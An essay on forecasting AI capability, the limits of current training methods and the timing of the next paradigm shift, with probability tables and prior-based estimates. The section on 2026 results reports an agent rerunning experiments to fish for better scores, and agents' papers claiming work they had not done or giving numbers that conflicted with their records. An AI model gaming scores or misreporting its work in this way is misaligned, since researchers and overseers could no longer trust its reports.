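In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated how much recent progress is not reflected in loss for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies directly to the leading closed models. If it does, about half of current progress comes from training after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used.

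Loss would be an even less useful measure for a system that kept learning after release, because its loss at release would be a poor guide to what it could do six months later. METR's time horizons would still apply to such a system, since they measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person, whatever kind of machine attempts them. But time horizons are harder than loss to forecast from computing power, and METR currently has too few tasks long enough to test the best models.

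## Judging how far the current paradigm can go

Trend lines give the speed of progress but no information about where it stops. METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and the early part of an S-curve looks much the same. On the standard S-curve, a quantity y with a ceiling K grows at the rate

r × (1 − y/K)

so a technology at a tenth of its ceiling still grows 90 percent as fast as one with no ceiling at all. Published estimates of the time horizon's doubling time differ by far more than that, so a slowdown of a tenth would go unnoticed. To judge where today's methods stop, forecasters have to look at what those methods use up, how they learn and which tasks they still fail.

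How far current methods can go determines how much the next paradigm shift matters to the economy. Suppose a tax authority wants AI to decide routine appeals. If today's methods can do this by 2030, the authority saves the same money on appeals whether a new paradigm arrives in 2033 or 2043. If today's methods never become reliable enough, the saving cannot begin before the shift.

### Data, money, power and chips

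Human-written text is the limit that researchers have estimated most carefully. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public text is about 300 trillion tokens, the fragments into which models split text. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if companies train small models on unusually large amounts of text to make them cheap to run. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Under Chinchilla scaling, the text a developer needs grows with the square root of computing power, so ten times the text supports a training run with 100 times the computing power. If training runs grow fourfold a year, the tenfold range in Epoch's estimate shifts the date by only a little over three years.

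The simplest way around the limit is to train on the same text again. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that gains start to diminish at about four passes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), small models trained on 200 million tokens eventually got worse with more repetition because they overfitted. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repeated passes, so a forecaster who added repetition to it would be counting it twice.

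Developers can also have a model rewrite existing text, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) extends the usual scaling law to cover this, adding one term for the share of rewritten text and another that penalises repetition. The experiment most like a leading developer's situation used only 5 billion tokens of natural text and a rewriter the same size as the model being trained. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text got worse after three passes through it. Adding rewrites worked better than repeating the natural text at every computing budget, and the new models outperformed their rewriters.

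This is good evidence that training on synthetic text doesn't limit a model to the level of the model that wrote the text. But the experiment used only about one sixty-thousandth of the estimated stock of text, and rewriting can't supply facts that nobody has written down. Developers can get some of those facts from video, or from AI agents acting in simulations and in the real world. The shortage of text will probably arrive about when Villalobos and colleagues expected, and will mostly make progress more expensive rather than stop it.

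Investment has a harder limit, because spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. If that grew 2.5 times a year, the average rate over the last decade, it would reach about $25 trillion in 2030, close to everything the world now invests in buildings, machines and infrastructure. At 1.7 times a year it would reach $5.4 trillion, which is enormous but conceivable if AI earns enough revenue. Spending will therefore almost certainly stop growing at 2.5 times a year before 2030. Companies can offset some of the slowdown with better algorithms, and if AI raises economic output, there will also be more money to invest.

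Chip sales suggest that the slowdown has begun. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, so spending has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the low value in the previous section's table. Demand has not slowed in the same way. *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so companies have to choose between serving customers and training better models.

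Electricity could become the tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power would require adding about 1.8 times as much electrical capacity each year as the year before, and the capacity added in 2030 would be about ten times that added in 2026. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projected far less growth, with consumption by all data centres slightly more than doubling between 2024 and 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) gave a more optimistic forecast for a single large training run, finding that one about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. Developers can build their own gas plants and spread a run over several sites, but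 both cost money that they also need for chips.

Genewein and colleagues think effective compute could plausibly grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade without a major obstacle, but that the current paradigm could also reach its natural limits by then. The estimates above are consistent with an outcome between these two, in which growth continues but slows in the late 2020s.

### Reinforcement learning and learning on the job

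Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since 2024, but part of its growth could happen only once. Companies started from a small base, so they could increase the computing they used for it much faster than their total budgets. The later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, now use at least as much computing as pretraining, so the amount they use can grow only about as fast as total budgets.

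There is also evidence that each further gain takes more compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from AI companies' published charts that developers would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and found that results followed an S-curve, with a ceiling that depended on the training recipe. Developers can still make progress because a better recipe can raise the ceiling, but a forecaster who extends one recipe's curve will eventually be wrong.

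One difficulty is that a pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took a minute or two days, so long tasks teach less per hour of computing. Developers can grade intermediate steps, or use methods such as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes as a way for an AI to teach itself from its previous mistakes. Any diminishing returns have not yet shown up as a slowdown in Epoch AI's index.

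Learning on the job is a different sort of limit, because more computing power does not obviously remove it. A released model's parameters are frozen, so it can consult notes about an employer's customers but doesn't gain skill from six months of serving them, as a new employee would. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt and then leave written advice for the next. If developers keep training a model on new material, it may lose old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

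The known workarounds for models' limited ability to learn on the job are longer working memory, retrieval from stored records, and frequent retraining. These are probably enough for jobs where experience consists mainly of facts, such as which supplier delivers late. It is much less clear that they are enough for a negotiator or a surgeon, whose experience is hard to write down.

### Who thinks today's methods are enough

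Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the best-known case that progress will continue with current methods. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that capability had risen smoothly for years while public opinion swung between excitement and disappointment, and that AI which outperforms the best people in most fields could be one or two years away, or considerably further. His argument is inductive, based on how more computing with a suitable training objective has repeatedly removed barriers that people had named. In an interview with Patel the next month, he said that learning on the job might not be a separate barrier, because a model can absorb a great deal from a long prompt. He did admit doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

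*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is often grouped with this view, but it also depends on new methods. AI systems become superhuman programmers in early 2027 and then help discover these methods, including a form of memory that does not pass through written text. Existing methods therefore only have to advance far enough to automate the search for their successors. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was giving a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

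Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in late 2025 that companies should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected that AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs, and pointed to continual learning, memory and long-term planning. The best argument that breakthroughs are needed is that current systems can win medals in mathematics but still make elementary mistakes.

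In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, attributed that unevenness to models generalising much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and beats a talented student who practised for 100, but who will probably have the worse career. On this view, companies raise the scores they train models for without giving the models the broad competence that such scores indicate in a person. Sutskever expected it to take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

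Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, thinks language is the wrong starting point. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, by LeCun's estimate, has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. LeCun has also argued that models that produce text piece by piece must go wrong over long stretches, because each piece adds a chance of error. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks work well on inputs similar to their training data but are unreliable on others, and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules.

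A 2025 poll seems to favour the doubters. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76 percent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics and a fifth from corporate research, were volunteers, so the percentage may not hold for the whole field. The wording is a bigger problem, because someone who expects today's methods to succeed after several refinements could reasonably answer "unlikely", since refinement is more than scaling up, and so could Hassabis. AAAI also published the result in March 2025, only six months after the first prominent reasoning model.

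Forecasts of dates are also hard to interpret. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated a 2023 survey as the latest large survey of AI researchers. Its median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing a question differently could shift the answer by ten to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also note that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

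### What the results of 2026 change

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and found that every step was valid.

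Few people had expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had put a 10 percent chance on anyone, human or AI, solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Millennium problems are a group of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI released two results in optimization. One is an AI-made algorithm that settles an old question about the efficiency of linear programming, the standard mathematics of allocating scarce resources. The other is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the geometry behind linear programming.

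These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only recombine what people have already worked out. They also refute LeCun's argument about accumulating errors in its simple form. If one line in a million contained an error that nobody corrected, a proof of 17 million lines would be sound about once in 24 million attempts. The actual proof is sound because Lean reports errors and the system can fix them. Where nothing reports the errors, the argument still partly holds.

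Marcus can claim some support from the same proof. Lean is a system of explicit symbols and rules, and in 2025 Marcus was already arguing that models that use such tools had vindicated the combined approach. But Genewein and colleagues count tool use as part of the current paradigm, so this dispute is about which approach deserves credit and doesn't affect an economic forecast. Tao said in March that a proof of the hypothesis would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Mathematicians have not yet studied enough of the proof to say whether it contains either. Because Alpöge worked with Claude, the proof is stronger evidence of what an expert can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

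The evidence on the other side comes from research whose results can't be checked automatically. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its main support is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team that included all three researchers. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

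The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave one paper two points out of six and the other one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents proposed research directions close to those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems for reviews. Those systems pointed out many of the problems the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the papers.

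Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But studies with other designs found similar weaknesses. Owen and Bye asked models to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which the models had never seen, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and described the reruns in its records as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents on follow-up research that scientists at US national laboratories had suggested. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave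 numbers that conflicted with its records.

The gap is wide, but the evidence that it is growing is weaker. Each study covers a single point in time, and nobody has yet repeated one on several generations of models. Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their task than models of a year earlier would have. The gap could still widen while both kinds of performance improve, if mathematics improves faster. Some of the failures also look fixable through training. A developer can reward an agent for using its budget and obeying a page limit. It is much harder to reward good judgement about which question deserves a year of work, because the grade arrives late and experts disagree about it.

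### What each kind of evidence means for paid work

The mathematical results apply most directly to work that can be checked easily and reliably, which includes more than mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted move of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery and repair of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Companies pay for both kinds of work, and a computer can test much of the result. But a problem's difficulty is a poor guide to its economic value. Commercial software already solves most linear programs quickly, so the new algorithm may save businesses very little, even though it answers a question experts had failed to answer for decades.

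AI's failures in open-ended research are evidence about managers, consultants, scientists and anyone else whose job includes deciding what is worth doing. They are weaker evidence about a clerk who settles insurance claims, because claims come with rules and a supervisor can check a sample. In that work, rare errors matter more than a lack of originality. Kapoor and others (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, expected AI to saturate existing benchmarks by 2028 but to remain unsuitable through at least 2029 for settings that require high assurance. Kokotajlo was a co-author, so people who disagree sharply about the long run can agree that high benchmark scores do not amount to automation.

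*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, and fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time, of at least 16 hours. The time horizon in OpenAI's daily work appears to be several times shorter, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. Converting METR's time horizons directly into hours of labour saved would therefore overstate the saving.

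### A probability for each ability

A forecaster can list the abilities the forecast depends on, set a dated test for each, and estimate the chance that systems built with today's methods will pass it in time. "Will the current paradigm reach AGI?" is a poor question for an economic forecast because the answer differs from one kind of work to another. Refinements to today's methods count as part of the current paradigm unless they meet the forecaster's definition of a shift. This distinction matters most for learning on the job. A system that takes notes and is regularly retrained belongs to the current paradigm, but a new way of learning that breaks the old trends does not.

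The probabilities below are judgements based on the evidence in this section, for a forecast to 2036. A reader who gives more weight to Amodei's argument would raise the lower probabilities, and one who agrees with LeCun would reduce the last one.

| Ability by 2036, at a cost below that of human labour | Probability that the current paradigm reaches it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long digital projects that software can check | 95% | Price and supply of computing |
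| Routine office work that a colleague can check in minutes | 90% | Unusual cases |
| Work that nobody rechecks, with no more errors than a qualified professional makes | 60% | Rare but serious errors |
| Learning a particular job over six months | 60% | Frozen parameters |
| Choosing and completing open-ended projects | 55% | Late and disputed measures of success |
| Manual work in unfamiliar places | 35% | Little suitable data; cost of robots |

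Each estimate can be split by whether the inputs keep growing. For learning on the job, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that effective compute grows at least fourfold a year until 2031, and that today's methods have a 70 percent chance of succeeding if it does and a 35 percent chance if it doesn't. The total is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.35, or about 60 percent. The split helps someone who disagrees say whether they dispute the forecast for compute, which depends on power supply, or the forecast for what models with frozen parameters can learn. The figure for manual work is the least certain, since almost none of the evidence above concerns robots.

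Most occupations need several of these abilities at once, and multiplying their probabilities is usually wrong because the abilities are not independent. A claims handler who works without supervision needs routine office skills, a professional's error rate and the ability to learn the job. If these were independent, the chance of achieving all three would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 32 percent. If the same advance in reliability and memory produced all three, the chance could be as high as 60 percent. The forecaster should estimate the chance for the whole occupation directly and check it against those two figures. On these numbers, the date of the next paradigm shift hardly affects a forecast for software testing, but there is a 40 to 68 percent chance that it matters for unsupervised claims handling.

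## Putting probabilities on the date of the next shift

Nobody can forecast the next paradigm shift by extrapolating a trend. METR can measure a new time horizon every few months, and forecasters fit a trend to the results, but there are no comparable measurements to use before a paradigm shift. Computing power and the number of researchers rise steadily, but nobody knows what level of either would produce a new way of learning.

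Past shifts are also too few to reveal much about timing. Suppose that only deep learning and the transformer count as shifts since AI research began in 1956. If shifts arrive at random at a steady average rate, two in 70 years gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to almost 200 years for the average gap between them. Forecasters have therefore turned to indirect evidence: how long the field has gone without a shift, how long comparable research projects took, how much searching remains, and what experts expect.

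### Waiting times

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb for how long something will last when its age is almost all one knows about it. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after a delicatessen in an anecdote about comedians' careers. In its usual form, if a years have passed since the last shift, the chance of no shift in the next t years is

a / (a + t)

The probability of no shift is one half when t = a, so the median wait is as long as the time already passed. It is three quarters when t = a/3, so there is a one-in-four chance of a shift by then.

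In May 2026, Scott Alexander applied the rule in Astral Codex Ten to answer people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance was another nine years, and the 25th percentile was three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median was 16 years and the 25th percentile was about five. So even if AGI does need a new paradigm, the rule gives a one-in-four chance that the new paradigm arrives within three to five years.

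The simplest alternative is a constant hazard rate h, for which the chance of no shift in t years is e^(−ht). Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that such a process is memoryless. A radioactive atom that has survived for an hour is as likely to decay in the next minute as it was at the start. A median wait of nine years implies an h of about 7.7 percent a year, and a median wait of 16 years implies about 4.3 percent.

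| Chance of a shift within | Lindy's law, 9 years since the last | Constant hazard, median 9 years | Lindy's law, 16 years since the last | Constant hazard, median 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 21% | 16% | 12% |
| 5 years | 36% | 32% | 24% | 19% |
| 10 years | 53% | 54% | 38% | 35% |
| 20 years | 69% | 79% | 56% | 58% |
| 30 years | 77% | 90% | 65% | 73% |

The choice between a constant hazard and Lindy's law hardly matters for a ten-year budget, but it matters a great deal for a pension fund. With a median wait of nine years, a constant hazard gives a 90 percent chance of a shift within 30 years, while Lindy's law takes 81 years to reach the same figure. The average wait under Lindy's law is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls so slowly, so forecasters using it should quote medians and percentiles, never means.

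The two rules are more closely related than the table suggests. Ord shows that Lindy's law follows from a constant hazard of unknown size. If a forecaster initially treats every rate as equally likely, each year without a shift is evidence against the higher rates, and the estimated hazard after t more such years is 1/(a + t). For the transformer, that is 11 percent a year now and would be 5.6 percent after nine more years without a shift. The estimate falls because the forecaster learns more about the underlying rate, which stays constant.

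But the nine years since the transformer can give very different median waits under different assumptions. In Mandelbrot's original version of the law, the average remaining life equals the age. The chance of no shift is then the square of the formula above, which gives a median wait of 3.7 years. Nassim Taleb, who popularised the law, has suggested a mechanism in which a thing's robustness drifts randomly until the thing fails. In Ord's analysis, that mechanism gives a median wait of three times the age, or 27 years.

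The rule also ignores almost everything else a forecaster knows. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by assuming that there is nothing special about the moment of observation. In 1969 Gott gave the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, applied the rule to a woman on her fiftieth birthday, and it gave her a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The rule fails there because it ignores what people know about human lifespans.

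Gott's tests went better. Of the 44 Broadway shows running on the day his 1993 article appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95 percent range. But that range for how much longer something will last runs from one thirty-ninth of its current age to 39 times that age. For the transformer, it would be about three months to 351 years.

The transformer came seven years after deep learning, which makes one shift in the 16 years since 2010. If all rates of paradigm shifts were equally likely beforehand, the chance of no shift in the next t years is now (16/(16 + t))². The median wait is then 6.6 years, and the chance of a shift within ten years is 62 percent. If instead every order of magnitude of the rate was equally likely, the chance of no shift is 16/(16 + t), the median wait rises to 16 years, and the ten-year chance of a shift falls to 38 percent. Both assumptions are common in statistics,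 and one shift is too little evidence to choose between them.

The estimate depends even more on what counts as a shift. If reasoning models count, the last shift was in 2024, and Lindy's law gives a median wait of only two years.

### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

Another approach starts from how hard building AGI looked before anyone tried it. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n trials without a success. If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt to build AGI, researchers had failed 64 times by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

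In March 2021 Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, explained why this figure is too high. The rule starts with a probability so high that its estimate is still too high after 64 failures. If the founders of the field had used it in 1956, they would have given themselves a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. With one trial a month the ten-year figure becomes 99 percent, and with one every two years it becomes 83 percent.

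Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The *first-trial probability*, f, is the chance of success on the first attempt. The number of *virtual successes*, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that first guess, and a higher number means that failures change it more slowly. The forecaster also has to choose the date from which failures count and the definition of a trial, which can be a year or a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

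1 / (1/f + n/v)

With f = 1/300, v = 1 and n = 64, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 0.27 percent. Each failed year adds one to the denominator, so the chance of no success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 363/379, and the chance of AGI by then is 4.2 percent. With ten virtual successes instead of one, the 64 failures would barely have lowered the chance for 2021, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 306.

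When v = 1, this is Lindy's law with a different starting age. The chance of no success in t years is 363/(363 + t), so a first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same effect as 299 extra years of failure. The guess about difficulty therefore outweighs the whole history of the field. Davidson's results show how much depends on it:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated in 2021 |
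|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.52% |

Davidson chose f by looking at comparable cases. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved took a median of 75 years, but the list left out failures, so the cautious estimate was 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in any year. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that Davidson put the upper limit at 1/130. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and preferred a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

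Davidson expected research effort and computing power to grow quickly, so counting trials by research effort raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 percent, and counting them by computing power raised it to 15 percent. His overall estimate was 8 percent, and plausible inputs gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

These estimates are now out of date. Applying the same formula with f = 1/300 to the 70 years up to the end of 2026 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent, because six more years have passed without AGI. In those six years, AI went from GPT-3 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers are to the goal, and acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. By 2026, it was no longer reasonable to leave it out.

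A commenter on the explainer *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* raised a more basic objection, that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and a constant chance of success is absurd. The commenter's example was that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying. The chance was zero until other discoveries made a bulb possible, and then it rose quickly. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison found a working filament by testing thousands of materials, each with a similar chance of success. The first commenter answered that Edison's tests covered only the last part of a much longer effort.

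The objection is right about how invention works, but it has less effect on the calculated probabilities. Davidson also modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. The yearly chance was much lower at first, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simple model's, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow for there being only one. In practice, f sets the chance of success over 50 or 100 years, and a forecaster can estimate that chance without identifying the first trial.

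All of this concerns AGI, which might arrive without a paradigm shift, just as a shift might arrive without AGI. Shifts have also happened before, so the formula has to count successes. With s successes in n trials, the chance for the next trial becomes

(v + s) / (v/f + n)

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 would have put the chance of a shift at 1 in 30 each year (f = 1/30), with v = 1. Deep learning and the transformer count as two shifts in the 70 years since, so the chance for 2027 is 3 in 100, and the chance of a shift by the end of 2036 is 25 percent. The starting guess matters less with these data included. Varying f from 1/100 to 1/10 moves the ten-year figure only from 16 to 30 percent. Counting the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed hand-written rules, as a third shift raises the ten-year figure from 25 to 32 percent. Starting the count in 2010, with the transformer as the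 only shift since then, gives 33 percent.

### How much searching is left

Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued that trends are a poor guide to tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, and estimated the difficulty of the missing discovery directly. The human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds. With an algorithm as good as the brain's, 10²⁴ operations should therefore be enough to train a system as capable as a person. The largest training runs passed that number in about 2023, so developers already have enough computing power. They also have enough data for most tasks, but they lack the algorithm.

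Evolution found such an algorithm, and physical limits imply that its search used far less than 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil estimated that people have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI so far. He then assumed that the discovery is equally likely to come in each order of magnitude between the amount already used and 10⁴⁵. If the total grows a thousandfold from 10³⁰ by 2030, the search will cover three of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20 percent chance of discovery by then. Erdil halved this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong, but thought the true chance was higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

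The calculation is simple enough to test by changing one or two numbers at a time.

| Operations used so far | Ceiling | Growth by 2030 | Chance of success by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 1,000-fold | 20% |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 1,000-fold | 16% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 1,000-fold | 30% |
| 10²⁶ | 10⁴⁰ | 1,000-fold | 21% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 1,000-fold | 15% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 100-fold | 13% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁴⁵ | 10,000-fold | 27% |

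Erdil's starting point is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, but this changes the result by only four percentage points. That is reassuring, because most AI computing goes to serving customers and training known designs, and it is unclear how much counts as a search for new algorithms. The growth rate and the ceiling matter more. The ceiling is probably too high, since researchers can reason about what to try and can study the brain, whereas evolution searched blindly.

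The 20 percent chance by 2030 comes mainly from a choice about how to represent ignorance, which is to spread the probability evenly across orders of magnitude. If the discovery were instead equally likely to come with each additional operation, almost all of the probability would lie just below the ceiling, and the chance by 2030 would be implausibly low, at about one in a trillion.

The method can be extended to the end of 2036. At Erdil's growth rate, the starting total of 10³⁰ would have reached about 10³¹ by now. If computing then grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, the total gains four orders of magnitude in ten years. That gives a probability of four out of 14, or 29 percent, which Erdil's halving reduces to about 14 percent. An algorithm as good as the brain's would be a shift by almost any definition, but smaller discoveries could also qualify, so if the model is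 right, the chance of some shift is higher.

### What experts expect

The largest survey of AI researchers shows how unstable expert judgement can be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 given in a similar survey in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by just one year, from 2061 to 2060.

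ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, so it was reasonable for researchers to change their minds. But if one good year for AI can move the median by 13 years, the earlier median deserved little confidence, and the next one may not deserve much more. Forecasts have also moved to later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when some respondents to the 2016 survey answered similar questions in 2019, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

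The wording of the question affects forecasts as much as news does. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and the other half for the chance by particular years. The median wait was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. Respondents also expected the automation of every occupation in 2116, 69 years later than the automation of every task, although an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain this gap, and they noted that AI experts are not known to be skilled at forecasting in general.

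One of the survey's questions has more or less been answered. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Williams reported that independent checking programs confirmed the proof. Although AI did not do this alone, the forecast was off by about 24 years. Experts who knew more about recent progress also disagreed. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent.

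Experts forecast more accurately when there is a trend to follow and the horizon is short. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median one-year forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Accuracy on those benchmarks gives little reason to trust the same people's forecasts of when an event will happen if there is no trend to follow.

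Some famous stories about people who misjudged an imminent invention are weaker evidence than they seem once one checks the source. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites a New York Times article from October 1903 that put powered flight "one million to ten million years" away, two months before the Wright brothers flew. The full passage is a joke about how long evolution took to give birds wings, and its author was a journalist rather than an engineer. The same page repeats, without a source, a story that Wilbur Wright had predicted a wait of a thousand years. A better example is Wright's recollection, in a 1908 speech, that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. He was wrong by 48 years, even though he knew as much about the problem as anyone alive.

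Knowing that something can be built, and even how, may not be enough to predict when it will be. The physicist Leo Szilard was among the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In 1939 he helped warn the American government about atomic bombs, but he could not have told it that the first test was six years away.

Collections of failed expert forecasts usually include only those that predicted advances too late. Some forecasts were too early, such as the one by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Because experts have erred in both directions, the record supports widening the range of dates rather than moving every expert's date earlier.

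None of these surveys asked about paradigm shifts. A survey that does should define the shift, give each wording to a random half of the sample, and publish the two sets of answers separately. A twofold difference between them, like the one Grace and colleagues found, would be a useful measure of how little the experts know.

### Broad distributions

Toby Ord argued for a similarly wide range of dates for transformative AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He argues that well-informed people disagree too much about its date for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Someone with a narrow range must believe that others with equally good evidence are almost certainly wrong, even though the other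 side is right about half the time in a disagreement between equals.

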